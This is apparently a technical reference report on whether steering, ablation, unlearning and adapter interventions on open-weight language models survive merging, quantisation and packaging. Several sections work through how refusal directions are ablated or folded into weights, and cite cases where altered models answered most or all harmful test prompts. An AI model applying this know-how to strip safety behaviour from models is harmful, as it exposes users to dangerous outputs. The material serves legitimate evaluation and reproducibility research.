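# Do test results for a model intervention still hold after the model is merged, quantised or packaged?

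## What is tested and what is shipped

Suppose a researcher trains a small adapter that stops a language model from giving out drug doses, and measures the change with the adapter loaded alongside the unmodified base model. Someone else then merges the adapter into the model's weights, quantises the result to 4 bits, and packages it with a chat template in a single file. A user downloads that file and runs it in a different program.

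The researcher tested the adapter alongside its base model, but the user is running a different version. Whether the results still hold for that version is an empirical question. The same question arises for nearly every way of changing an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download).

An intervention is a deliberate change to a trained model's activations or weights, meant to alter a particular behaviour. The research model is the version of the model on which the intervention was first tested. The final artifact is the exact set of weight files, configuration, tokenizer, chat template and serving settings that users run. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) uses "intervention" more broadly and counts compression as one. This report treats compression as a packaging step, which makes it easier to ask how it affects other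 interventions.

The tested and shipped forms of a model often differ visibly. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents, ran five open-weight models in five different storage formats. Only one was in bf16, the 16-bit format developers use to publish most open weights.

### Where the change lives

A language model splits text into tokens and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers, each of which adds to the vector. These intermediate values are called activations, and they change with the input. The layers multiply the activations by fixed numbers called weights.

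Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights alone. A piece of code called a hook adds a steering vector v to an activation z, giving z + αv, where α sets the strength. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a common recipe for v, which is to average the activations over prompts that bring out the behaviour and subtract the average over prompts that bring out its opposite. The change consists of a few thousand numbers and the code that adds them, so removing the code restores the original model.

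Unlike steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations, directional ablation removes their component along a chosen direction. For a direction r of length one, the hook replaces each activation x with x − (x·r)r. Researchers use it when a single direction seems to control a behaviour, such as refusing requests. A cruder method is to zero individual neurons. Zhang and colleagues describe work in which switching off the neurons that respond mainly to Chinese made a multilingual model shift into English. In both cases, as with steering, code that runs alongside the model makes the change.

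Factual editing changes a model's weights to alter particular facts. MEMIT, a popular editor, computes changes to the weight matrices of a few layers. Kolbeinsson and colleagues score an edit on whether the model gives the new answer, whether it still does so when the question is reworded, and whether its answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model, and it also usually changes the weights. Some methods lower the probability of the unwanted text, and some of these add a training term to preserve the model's other predictions. Another method, RMU, disrupts the model's internal representations of inputs on the unwanted subject. Kolbeinsson and colleagues measure unlearning with WMDP, a set of four-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, where random guessing scores 25%. They caution that WMDP is an imperfect measure of unlearning.

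An adapter adds a small set of trained weights to a model without changing the original ones. The most common kind is LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer computes with W + sBA, where s is a scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. These are stored in a small separate file until someone merges them into W. An adapter can encode almost any kind of change, including a factual edit or a tendency to refuse requests.

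### From the research model to stored weights

An ordinary weight file cannot store a hook. Widely used programs for running open models, such as vLLM and llama.cpp, load the weights and run their own code for the layers. A steering vector or an ablation therefore reaches ordinary users only if someone writes it into the weights or the serving program can apply it. Weight changes can reproduce some hooks exactly and others only roughly, so writing an intervention into the weights can change how strong its effect is and where in the model it acts.

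Merging an adapter means computing W + sBA once and storing only the sum. People do this because a merged model has no extra latency, as Hugging Face's documentation notes. *BYOD* (2026), a paper on converting language models into diffusion models, states that the merged and separate forms are equivalent up to floating-point rounding. Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026), in *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, write the stored weight as W′ = Q(W + sBA), where Q rounds to the format of the released file.

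Most of the later problems start with rounding. A format with a fixed number of bits can represent only certain values, so anything in between is rounded to the nearest one. Bf16 uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the fraction. That gives 128 evenly spaced steps between one power of two and the next, so the gaps grow with the size of the weight. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. If a stored weight is 0.02002, adding 0.00005 leaves it unchanged after rounding, while adding 0.00007 moves it a full step of 0.00012, which is more than the update itself. Sandha and colleagues estimate that an update must be at least 0.2–0.4% of a weight's size to change it in bf16, so a small update can largely vanish in a merge.

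Quantisation is the same operation on a coarser grid. It stores weights, and sometimes activations, with fewer bits. The tools generally divide a matrix into blocks and give each block a scale, so that the few available codes cover the values in it. In the 4-bit format NVFP4, a block whose largest weight is 0.06 can store magnitudes of roughly 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.015, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.06. With the scale fixed, a weight stored as 0.02 has to fall by 0.0025 or rise by 0.005 before its code changes. That is about 40 to 80 times the change needed in bf16, so a modified weight and its original can easily end up with the same code.

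The names that appear on packaged models refer to different kinds of thing:

- INT8 is a number format: a whole number from −128 to 127 for each weight, times a shared scale, which makes an even grid.
- NF4 is a 4-bit format with 16 unevenly spaced values, chosen to suit weights that follow a normal distribution.
- NVFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format with an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights and a 32-bit scale for the whole tensor.
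- GPTQ is a method of rounding. It works through a layer's weights in order and adjusts the ones still to come, so as to cancel the error on a sample of calibration text.
- AWQ is another method. Before rounding, it rescales the weight channels that meet the largest activations, so that they lose less.
- GGUF is a file format, and the weights inside it may have anything from 32 bits down to about 2.

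Labels such as "NVFP4" and "4-bit" don't give the precision of every part of a model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an NVFP4 release in which only the routed experts, the sub-networks that a router picks for each token, are in NVFP4, while attention and embeddings stay in bf16. The popular "4-bit" setting Q4_K_M in llama.cpp stores tensors in several formats. The documentation of llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists it at 4.89 bits per weight for Llama 3.1 8B, with the file shrinking from 14.96 to 4.58 GiB.

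Two copies with the same label can also behave differently. *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents* (2026) compares 3-bit GPTQ copies of the same models that were quantised with different calibration samples. Swapping one copy for another produced 17.3 percentage points of turnover, close to the 18.8 points from swapping in the bf16 model.

### From stored weights to a running model

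Developers usually publish weights as a folder of files for PyTorch, but many users want one GGUF file. GGUF is specified by ggml, the library under llama.cpp. A GGUF file contains the weights and everything needed to load them, and the specification allows the weights to differ from the original through quantisation or other optimisations. The usual route is to convert the folder to a 16-bit GGUF with llama.cpp, quantise that to Q4_K_M and run the result. *Scaling Audio Models Efficiently* (2026) took a different route with NF4, merging its fine-tuned weights, saving them and reloading them in 4 bits. The program then expanded the 4-bit codes back to 16 bits for the arithmetic.

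Conversion can itself introduce differences, since the converter has to map every tensor onto another program's implementation of the architecture. The llama.cpp project provides a routine for people adding a new model. It compares the converted model's logits (raw scores for each possible next token) with the original's before any quantising.

The tokenizer and chat template don't change the model's weights, but they do change its input. The tokenizer maps text to numbered tokens, and the template wraps each message in markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* describes the template as a script in the file's metadata and says that one model may have several, such as one with tool calling and one without. An intervention may therefore be tested with one prompt format and used with another. Unsloth's *Troubleshooting Inference* page lists a wrong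 chat template as the most common cause when a model does well in Unsloth's own fine-tuning software but badly after export. This claim is based on the toolmaker's support experience, not a measured rate, but it suggests checking the template before looking for a fault in the weights.

Then a program has to run the file. Each serving program has its own low-level routines, or kernels. It may process several requests in one batch and store its cache of earlier tokens at lower precision than the weights. Sandha and colleagues served a bf16 model with an 8-bit cache. Their adapter changed the training loss by only a few ten-thousandths of a nat per action token, and a single operation that differed between the training library and the serving program could shift the loss by more than that. This step also includes sampling settings, default system prompts and the default for "thinking" mode.

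Readers can tell little from a model's name about which version someone tested. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists repository revision, tokenizer, template, weight format, engine version and thinking defaults among the things that can change a measurement. Repeating a test exactly on a quantised copy also requires, among other things, the parent checkpoint, the quantiser's version, the source of the calibration text and a list of the layers left unquantised.

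### Same weights, same outputs, same effect

Did the weights stay the same? Did the outputs? Did the intervention's effect? People often answer one of these questions with evidence about another.

The same weights can produce different outputs in different programs. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) gave the same 2,400 questions to two models built to choose from fixed options. Moving the bf16 weights from one program to another changed between 6 and 16 answers. Quantising to 4 bits had a much larger effect, changing 84 to 139 answers compared with bf16 in the same program.

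Two adapters can keep the same share of their weight change after packaging but differ in how much of their behaviour survives. Sandha and colleagues found that rounding to bf16 kept 34% of the norm of their adapter's update. Their released model, whose training had run through the rounded weights throughout, improved on its base. An ordinary adapter with the same training data and objective kept the same share of its update but lost most of its benchmark gain. Sandha and colleagues work at Abacus.AI, which released the model, and they made the comparison themselves.

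The natural measure for outputs is the agreement rate, the share of test prompts on which two versions give the same scored answer. Average accuracy is a poor substitute. In *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026), an 8-bit copy of a 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 49.5% and the original scored 49.6%, but 5.0% of their answers differed. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) gives the arithmetic. Let p₁₀ be the share of questions that only the original gets right and p₀₁ the share that only the copy gets right. The gap in accuracy is p₁₀ − p₀₁, so equal accuracy shows only that the two shares are equal, and both could be large.

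High agreement can hide a lost effect, because many interventions change the answers to only a few prompts. If an edit changes the answers to 20 of 1,000 test prompts, a packaged model that has lost the edit completely will still agree with the research model on the other 980, or 98%. Agreement can also be low when headline rates change little. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared adapters before and after merging under a rule that required 99% agreement and closely matching headline rates. Only 3 of 51 checkpoints met the rule, although most of the headline rates changed little.

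### The retained effect

To answer the question about the effect, a tester needs four scores on the same test: the unmodified and the modified model, each in research form and in packaged form. The effect in either form is the modified model's score minus the unmodified model's score. Dividing one effect by the other gives the retained effect:

retained effect = (modified − unmodified, both packaged) ÷ (modified − unmodified, both in research form)

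Here is an invented example. A researcher unlearns a subject and checks it with an open-answer knowledge test on which guessing earns nothing.

| Invented scores | Research form (bf16) | Packaged form (4-bit) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 60 | 58 |
| Modified model | 10 | 45 |
| Effect | −50 | −13 |

Unlearning took away 50 points in bf16 and takes away 13 in the 4-bit file. The retained effect is 13 ÷ 50, or 26%.

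Testers are most likely to skip the unmodified packaged model, since nobody plans to ship it. Without it, a tester would compare the packaged score of 45 with the original 60, count 15 points of forgetting and report a retained effect of 30%. The error is small here because quantisation lowered the unmodified model's score by only 2 points. If it had lowered the score by 15, the unmodified model would also score 45 in 4-bit form and the retained effect would be zero, but the tester would still report 30%. Kolbeinsson and colleagues score a modified model before and after compression and take the difference. That difference also includes the effect compression has on an unmodified model, which testers can subtract if they also score the unmodified packaged model.

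Both models have to be packaged with the same quantiser and settings, calibration text, template and serving program. Otherwise the effect measured after packaging includes any difference between the two packaging processes.

The ratio can exceed 100% if packaging strengthens the effect, and it is negative if packaging reverses the effect. It is unreliable when the original effect is small. If an intervention moves a score by 2 points in research form and 1 point in packaged form, the retained effect is 50%. A one-point sampling error in any one of the four scores would change that figure to 0%, 33% or 100%, so the four scores should appear next to the percentage.

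## Writing a steering change into the weights

Algebra can usually settle whether a particular hook has an exact equivalent in the weights, before rounding comes into it.

Each layer of a language model consists of attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small network that works on one token at a time. Both end in a matrix whose output the model adds to the token's vector, called the residual stream. This vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table. Only the embedding table and the output matrices write to the stream, so they are the natural places to put a steering change.

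### Adding a vector

A matrix W with a bias b turns an input t into Wt + b. If a hook then adds αv, the result is Wt + (b + αv), so replacing b with b + αv reproduces the hook for every input. *Why Steering Works* (2026) writes steering as this kind of bias adjustment. If the hook acts on the residual stream after a layer, the new bias goes on that layer's MLP output matrix, because the MLP's output is the last thing the layer adds to the stream.

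Many models have no bias terms that could hold a constant offset. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, note that Gemma and Llama lack them. Without a bias, a matrix always turns a zero input into a zero output, so no choice of W can add a constant. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, state that a constant offset "cannot be absorbed into weights", which is right for a model without biases. Someone could add a new bias tensor to the file, but the model's configuration and every program that loads the model would have to support the extra tensor.

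### Removing a direction

For a unit direction d, the ablation hook turns x into x − d(dᵀx), where dᵀx is a dot product. Suppose the stream holds x and an output matrix W is about to add Wt. Ablating the sum gives

x + Wt − d(dᵀx) − d(dᵀWt).

If x already has no component along d, the third term is zero. What remains is x + (W − d(dᵀW))t, so the edited matrix

W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

has the same effect as the hook. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) gives this proof. It depends on the condition about x, which holds only if every earlier write has gone through the same ablation. The first write is the embedding. Projecting d out of the embedding table gives the stream a clean start, and each edited matrix then keeps it clean.

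Glass and colleagues say that the token embeddings, attention output matrices and MLP output matrices normally need editing. Any bias on these matrices needs the same projection, b′ = b − d(dᵀb).

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, call the hook and the weight edit "mathematically identical in effect" and use them interchangeably. The equivalence holds in exact arithmetic if the model meets the conditions of the proof.

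*WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) gives a more general rule. A hook folds into a linear layer exactly when it is affine, meaning that it replaces x with Mx + c for a fixed matrix M and a fixed vector c. If x is the output of a layer with weight matrix W and bias b, the new weight matrix is MW and the new bias is Mb + c. Adding a vector is the case where M is the identity matrix I and c = αv, and ablation is the case where M = I − ddᵀ and c = 0.

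Affine hooks can also steer each activation differently. Zhu and Khalili train a quadratic classifier for a concept and steer along its gradient, which is an affine function of the activation. They prove that a smooth classifier has an affine gradient only if it is a polynomial of degree two or lower. With any other smooth classifier, the program has to recompute the steering direction as the model runs. Their method still needs a bias wherever c isn't zero.

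Partial ablation and amplification need more care than full ablation. Glass and colleagues amplify a direction d by replacing W with W′ = W + a·d(dᵀW), where the strength a is set for each layer. They derived a brevity direction from prompts that ask for short and long answers, and amplifying it cut the mean response from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens across five models. This edit is equivalent to a hook on the output of each matrix, but not to a hook that rescales the whole residual stream after every write, because that hook rescales earlier contributions again each time.

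Editing the matrices and hooking the stream can give very different results. Suppose three matrices each write 1 unit along d, and the aim is to halve the component along d. Editing the matrices halves each write, so the stream ends up with 1.5 units. A hook that halves the stream's whole component along d after each write leaves 0.5 units, then 0.75, then 0.875. These figures are this reference's own calculation. Full ablation avoids the problem because removing a direction twice is the same as removing it once.

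### Where the conversion fails

If someone leaves one output matrix unedited, whatever it writes along d stays in the residual stream. The edited matrices can't write along d, so they can't cancel it. A hook at every layer would have removed it at the next layer.

Missing a matrix when editing the weights could lose almost none of the intervention's effect or most of it, depending on the matrix. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, removed a refusal direction from the outputs of individual attention and MLP parts in four models. Removing it from only 28–48% of the parts before a chosen layer kept 88–101% of the effect of ablating it from the residual stream at that layer. When they removed it from only the remaining parts, the models gave harmful answers to 1.6%, 3.3%, 17.8% and 34.6% of harmful prompts. These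 results are for refusal, and other behaviours may be spread differently across the parts.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert has its own output matrix. Yamaguchi and colleagues edited every expert matrix of GPT-OSS-20B separately, using the same direction d. This removes d from the layer's output exactly, because that output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs. If no expert's output has a component along d, neither does the sum, whatever the router's weights. Tests can easily miss an unedited expert, since it affects only the tokens the router sends to it.

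Some models, including Gemma, use the embedding table again at the end to turn the last activation into logits, so editing the table also changes that step. Before that step, the activation passes through a normalisation layer, which can bring back a component along d. This component affects the logits in the hooked model but not in the edited one. Storing a separate, unedited copy of the table for the final step avoids this difference.

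Weights also act on every token, whereas a hook can be selective. *Topological Steering* (2026) describes a hook that adds its vector only at the last token position at each generation step, so most of the prompt passes through unsteered. A bias would steer the whole prompt. Other hooks steer only when a detector fires, so they switch between two maps, which a single fixed matrix and bias can't do.

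A hook that ablates the stream at just one layer is also hard to convert into a weight edit. Editing all the matrices before that layer would ablate the stream at the right point, but it would also change what the earlier layers read, which the hook does not do.

### A normalisation layer in the way

RMSNorm, the usual normalisation layer, divides a vector by the root mean square (RMS) of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a stored gain. Llama models apply it to the inputs of the attention and MLP blocks, and add the results of the output matrices directly to the residual stream. *Steer2Edit* (2026), which turns steering vectors into edits of individual components, assumes this layout.

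Other models also normalise what these parts write. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) describes an RMSNorm after both the attention and the MLP output in Gemma-3 models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 also normalise both outputs before adding them to the stream. In these models, an edit to the matrix acts before the normalisation, while a hook on the stream acts after it.

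A two-dimensional example, calculated for this reference, shows the consequences. The matrix output is (3, 4), the gains are (1, 2) and d = (1, 1)/√2.

| Change | Output of the matrix | Added to the stream | Component along d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 4) | (0.85, 2.26) | 2.20 |
| Hook after normalisation | (3, 4) | (−0.71, 0.71) | 0 |
| Matrix edited with d | (−0.5, 0.5) | (−1, 2) | 0.71 |
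| Matrix edited with the gain-weighted direction | (0.8, −0.4) | (1.26, −1.26) | 0 |

With no change, the RMS of (3, 4) is 3.54. Dividing by it gives (0.85, 1.13), and applying the gains gives (0.85, 2.26). The hook then removes the component along d, leaving (−0.71, 0.71).

Editing the matrix with d makes its output (−0.5, 0.5), which has no component along d. The normalisation scales this up to (−1, 1), and the gains double the second entry. The result, (−1, 2), has a component along d again.

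Allowing for the gains in advance removes the component along d, but in this example the resulting vector points the opposite way from the hook's result. Multiplying d by the gains and rescaling it to length one gives (1, 2)/√5. Projecting this direction out of the matrix leaves (0.8, −0.4), which the normalisation turns into (1.26, −1.26). A tester who checked only the component along d would pass this edit because that component is zero.

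No other matrix would reproduce the hook here either. For any input, this normalisation layer's output divided by the gains has an RMS of 1. The hook's result divided by the gains is (−0.71, 0.35), which has an RMS of 0.56.

Even if both gains were 1, the hook would leave (−0.14, 0.14) and the edited matrix would produce (−1, 1), which has the right direction but is seven times too long. The error is this large because d carries 98% of the squared length of (3, 4). In a vector with thousands of entries, one direction would normally carry much less. If d carried 10%, the edited output would be only about 5% too long. Some error is certain in principle, but its size depends on the model and the direction.

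The projection can't go into the normalisation layer unless d lies along a single axis. Zhu and Khalili show that the layer's gains can absorb a map only if the map rescales each entry separately, and ablation along any other d mixes the entries. Normalisation also causes a problem for added vectors, because a bias on the matrix is applied before it, so the bias's final size varies from token to token.

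*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* shows how large the scaling can be in a real model, OLMo. It adds up the contributions of individual attention heads and compares the sum with the actual total, so a correct calculation should give a ratio of 1. The ratio for OLMo was 3.05 without the normalisation and 0.9999 with it. For Llama-3.1, which needs no correction, it was 1.0008. The correction is exact only for a given token, because the RMS differs between tokens while the weights in a file are the same for all of them.

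*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) quotes the model card for an altered version of Gemma-2-9B, whose developer reports that the weight edit "did not produce the same results as regular interventions" because RMSNorm layers come before the residual stream. The developer therefore used a different procedure.

Messenger measured the cosine similarity between the refusal directions in this model and the original, and did the same for a Llama-3.1-8B model altered by the standard weight edit. The average was 0.84 for Gemma and 0.45 for Llama, where 1 means an unchanged direction. Yet the altered Gemma model complied with all 20 harmful test prompts, while the original complied with 5%. The two altered models came from different procedures, so the difference between their averages doesn't measure the effect of normalisation. The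 evidence that the weight edit failed is the card's statement, which agrees with the algebra but includes no numbers.

### What the equivalence proofs cover

Several recent papers prove that changes to weights and changes to activations are equivalent, but the proofs hold either for one token at a time or only approximately, for small changes. They therefore don't show that the failed conversions could have worked.

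Goldwaser and colleagues ask whether a weight change can stand in for a prompt. Let z be the input to an MLP matrix W without the prompt, and z_C the input with it. They add

ΔW = W(z_C − z)zᵀ/‖z‖²

to the matrix. When the new matrix reads z, the factor zᵀz/‖z‖² equals 1, so the output is Wz + W(z_C − z) = Wz_C, just as if the prompt were there. A change to the gains of the output normalisation supplies the rest. The result is exact even for a Gemma-style layer, provided that no entry of the normalised output is zero.

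However, ΔW contains z, which is different for every token. The paper's experiments on Gemma 3 computed new weights for each generated token. The paper also reports that the formula was numerically unstable in low-precision formats. A released file has one set of weights for all tokens, so this theorem doesn't provide a way to build a steering hook into the file.

*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares small weight changes with small activation shifts. Shifting an MLP's input by Δh has the same first-order effect as changing its input matrices to produce the same shift in their outputs. The omitted terms grow with the square of the change, so the match gets worse as steering gets stronger. Changing the MLP's output matrix adds a term that steering after the MLP can reproduce but steering before it can't.

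They also find that even the best choice of weights can't fully reproduce steering. In their simplified layer, the output is x + WF(x), where x is what the stream already held and F(x) is what the MLP computes from it. A linear steering map on the layer's output multiplies both terms, but changing W leaves the x term alone. This is why a one-layer ablation is hard to write into that layer's weights. Ablation at every write is easier because earlier ablations have already removed the direction from x, so the map leaves x unchanged.

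Adila and colleagues trained steering maps whose average accuracy came within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning's. The two methods were trained separately, so their similar accuracy doesn't mean that one can be converted into the other.

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) do the reverse and turn adapters into steering vectors. They measure how fast an activation changes as the adapter's strength s rises from zero, and use that rate as the vector. Their bound on the error grows with s², so doubling the strength can roughly quadruple the error. They also average the rate over a sample of prompts, which adds a second error because the rate differs between prompts. A test of the vector is therefore only indirect evidence about the adapter.

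### Checking a conversion

Running the same comparison twice separates conversion mistakes from rounding effects. The first run should use fp32, a 32-bit format with much smaller rounding errors than bf16. The tester gives the hooked model and the rewritten model the same tokens and compares their residual streams after every layer, then their logits. If the conversion is exact, the differences should be no larger than fp32 rounding can explain.

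For an ablation, the tester can also compute dᵀx after every write and look for a missed matrix at the first place where the result is clearly nonzero. But the normalisation example shows that a zero result isn't enough, so the full vectors have to match too. For an added vector, subtracting the unmodified model's stream from the rewritten model's should give αv at every position just after the new bias. The test prompts need to be varied enough to reach every expert and long enough to expose a hook that acts only on some positions.

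Comparing generated text is harder, because a single different token can change what two otherwise similar models generate next. Goldwaser and colleagues recorded each disagreement, then made the rewritten model continue with the original model's token so that both kept working from the same text. At each step they measured the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' token probabilities) and the largest difference between the models' logits.

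For the second run, the tester computes W′ in fp32, rounds it once to the storage format and repeats the comparison. Rounding changes each entry separately, so a small component along d can return even after a perfect conversion.

Neither run replaces a test of the behaviour, especially if someone trains the model further. Glass and colleagues fine-tuned their rewritten models on ordinary instruction data, and the refusal ablation lost 69% of its effect on average. Yet across all their training runs, fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the weight edit, so inspecting the weights would have suggested that the intervention was intact.

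If the two models already differ in fp32, either the conversion is wrong or the hook has no exact equivalent in that architecture. Storing the weights more precisely won't fix either problem.

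## Merging an adapter into the stored weights

Unlike some steering hooks, an adapter always has an exact equivalent in the weights, because its update sBA is a matrix of the same shape as W. A correct merge can still weaken the adapter's effect, because the sum W + sBA is rounded to the number format of the stored file.

### Updates smaller than half a step

A published bf16 weight is already a value that bf16 can represent, so an update changes it only if the update is larger than half the gap to the next representable value. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.000122 and half of it is about 0.000061, so an update of 0.00005 is lost and one of 0.0001 is rounded up to 0.000122.

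The effect of rounding depends on where the weights start as well as on the grid spacing. If the weights were spread evenly between the grid values before the update, adding 0.00005 to each would carry about 41% of them past a midpoint. Each of those would round to a value 0.000122 higher, so the average change would still be 0.00005. When every weight starts on the grid, none of them moves, and the errors don't cancel out however many weights there are.

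Because the spacing grows with the size of the weight, the same update can survive on one weight and disappear on another:

| Stored weight near | Grid spacing | Adding 0.00005 changes it by | Adding 0.0001 changes it by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.000031 | 0.000061 | 0.000092 |
| 0.02 | 0.000122 | 0 | 0.000122 |
| 0.05 | 0.000244 | 0 | 0 |

So the base weights partly decide which changes survive, regardless of how much each change contributes to the new behaviour.

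### How much survives in a large model

Sandha and colleagues measured this loss for an adapter that improves a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA Nemotron model at multi-step coding tasks. They kept the update small to avoid changing the model's other behaviour. The median entry of the update was 1.5% of one bf16 grid step, and only 2.6% of the entries were large enough to change a weight.

These few entries were the largest in the update, and rounding moved each corresponding weight by at least a full step. They produced the stored change mentioned earlier, whose norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) was 34% of the update's.

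NVIDIA also publishes this model in a mixture of NVFP4 and FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format whose grid is 16 times coarser than that of bf16. Merging the same adapter into that release kept far less of the update:

| Part of the model | Norm of the update | Change in the bf16 release | Change in the FP8/NVFP4 release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.0293 | 0.0100 (34%) | 0.0036 (12%, in FP8) |
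| Mamba layers, an alternative to attention | 0.0937 | 0.0301 (32%) | 0.0073 (8%, in FP8) |
| Shared experts, which process every token | 0.0742 | 0.0274 (37%) | 0 (0%, in NVFP4) |
| All of these | 0.1231 | 0.0419 (34%) | 0.0082 (7%) |

In bf16 the three parts kept similar shares, so the loss seems to come from the number format rather than from one kind of layer. In the shared experts of the NVFP4 release, the merge changed none of the 4-bit codes.

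These shares overstate how much of the update survived, because the stored change also points in a different direction from the update. In bf16, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.26, so about 9% of the update (0.34 × 0.26) survived along its original direction.

Larger adapter updates keep a larger share of their norm when merged into bf16 weights. The same adapter kept 7% after 5 training steps, 34% after 100 and 38% after 158. Making an adapter stronger therefore reduces the share lost in merging, but it may also cause unintended changes in behaviour.

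### From lost weight changes to lost behaviour

A merge can discard most of an update and still leave the behaviour nearly intact, so the merged model itself needs testing. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* reports such tests for 51 adapters. Consistency training teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not the prompt contains a cue, such as a user's guess. The adapters covered 17 combinations of method and model, with three random seeds each, on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

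The researchers had trained the adapters unmerged but run their early tests on merged models. Before looking at any results of the comparison, they fixed a rule for when the merged results could stand:

- The merged and unmerged versions had to give the same answer on at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts.
- Each of three headline rates had to differ by no more than 0.02. Two of these were the shares of correct answers that a wrong cue overturned, one for the kind of cue used in training and one for five other kinds. The third was accuracy without a cue.

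Agreement ranged from 92.4% to 99.1%, and only 3 of the 51 checkpoints passed. But the headline rates, averaged over seeds, changed by at most 0.02 for every method except rate matching. That method uses reinforcement learning to make the model give the cued answer about as often with the cue as without it.

Merging weakened rate matching on both models. On Gemma, cue following rose by 0.033 for the trained cue and by 0.059 for the other kinds of cue. On Llama, it rose by 0.013 for the trained cue and by 0.025 for the other kinds.

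An unmodified bf16 model has no adapter to merge, so the retained effect can be measured against the same baseline before and after merging. Rate matching had cut Gemma's rate of following the trained cue from 0.490 to 0.091, a drop of 0.399. Merging raised the rate by 0.033, so about 92% of the effect remained. For the other kinds of cue, roughly 80% remained. A user of the merged model would still see a large improvement, but a researcher comparing methods could misjudge its size.

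The researchers suggest that rounding erased part of a small update spread over many weights. Another of their experiments, on a variant of rate matching, supports this. The variant adapted the same parts of Gemma with ten times the learning rate and an extra reward term, and merging barely changed its headline rates.

The rule was strict, since one per cent of 3,406 prompts is 34 answers, and failing it doesn't always mean that an intervention stopped working. An unmerged adapter adds its output in a separate step with its own rounding, so some answers might change even if merging preserved every weight change. For most methods the changed answers roughly cancelled out, so the merged models gave usable averages but not reliable answers to individual prompts.

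After the check, the researchers reran their adapter results unmerged, except for one test that used another team's merged pipeline. They warn that this test may understate the effect of rate matching. They also chose the learning rates again, having first chosen them on merged models. Two of the ten choices changed, both on Gemma. For the repeat on Gemma, the researchers also read the model's answers in a different way, so merging may not be the only reason for those changes.

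Sandha and colleagues report a more serious failure. These are the scores behind the comparison mentioned earlier, between their released model and an ordinary adapter trained on the same data:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Base, as NVIDIA reports it | 60.7 | 71.1 |
| Base, in Sandha and colleagues' own test setup | 63.3 | not reported |
| Ordinary adapter, merged | 63.5 | 70.5 |
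| Adapter trained through the rounding | 69.1 | 72.3 |

Both are coding benchmarks. The merged ordinary adapter was no better than the base model in the same setup. The merged model loaded and ran normally, with no error message.

This comparison doesn't show how much of the ordinary adapter's effect survived merging, because Sandha and colleagues report no score for it before merging. It might have improved the model only slightly even then. Its training also left out the 8-bit rounding that the serving program applies inside attention. In tests on a smaller model, that omission removed more than half of an adapter's gain. The researchers also chose which checkpoint to release partly by its score on 67 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks. Rounding the weights probably explains some of the 5.6-point gap between the two adapters, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

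### Training through the rounding

Sandha and colleagues propose training the part of the update that survives rounding, rather than making more of it survive. At every step, the training program adds the adapter to the base weights, rounds the sum exactly as the export will, and computes the loss with the rounded weights. The slope of a rounding function is zero almost everywhere, which would stop all learning, so the program passes the gradient back to A and B as if the rounding weren't there.

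A and B stay in fp32, where small changes can add up. Suppose each training step adds 0.00002 to the update for a weight near 0.02. The first three steps leave the rounded weight unchanged. The fourth brings the total to 0.00008, which is past the midpoint between two representable values, so the rounded weight increases by 0.000122. The next loss reflects this change, so later steps can build on it or reverse it.

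After exporting the bf16 model, Sandha and colleagues recomputed all 5.09 billion adapted weights from the base model and the adapter. Every one matched the released file.

The method works less well on coarse grids. In a first attempt on the FP8/NVFP4 release, the rounded weights hardly moved, so the loss stayed at the base model's value while the adapter grew without useful feedback. After 80 steps, the weights had moved about a tenth as far as in the best checkpoints. Sandha and colleagues then quadrupled the learning rate for the FP8 layers, left the 4-bit experts frozen and trained some layers that NVIDIA stores in bf16. The resulting model gained 0.7 to 3.0 points on five coding benchmarks, compared with 1.2 to 8.4 points for the bf16 model. These gains are mostly measured against NVIDIA's published scores.

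Rounding can also erase updates during training. If a program keeps the model's weights only in bf16, it rounds them after every step. A thousand steps of 0.00001 in the same direction should move a weight near 0.02 by 0.01, but rounding returns the weight to its starting value after each step. Sandha and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shubham Singh in which rounding erased most of the updates to a vision-language-action model, which controls robots. Keeping an fp32 copy of the weights during training prevents the problem.

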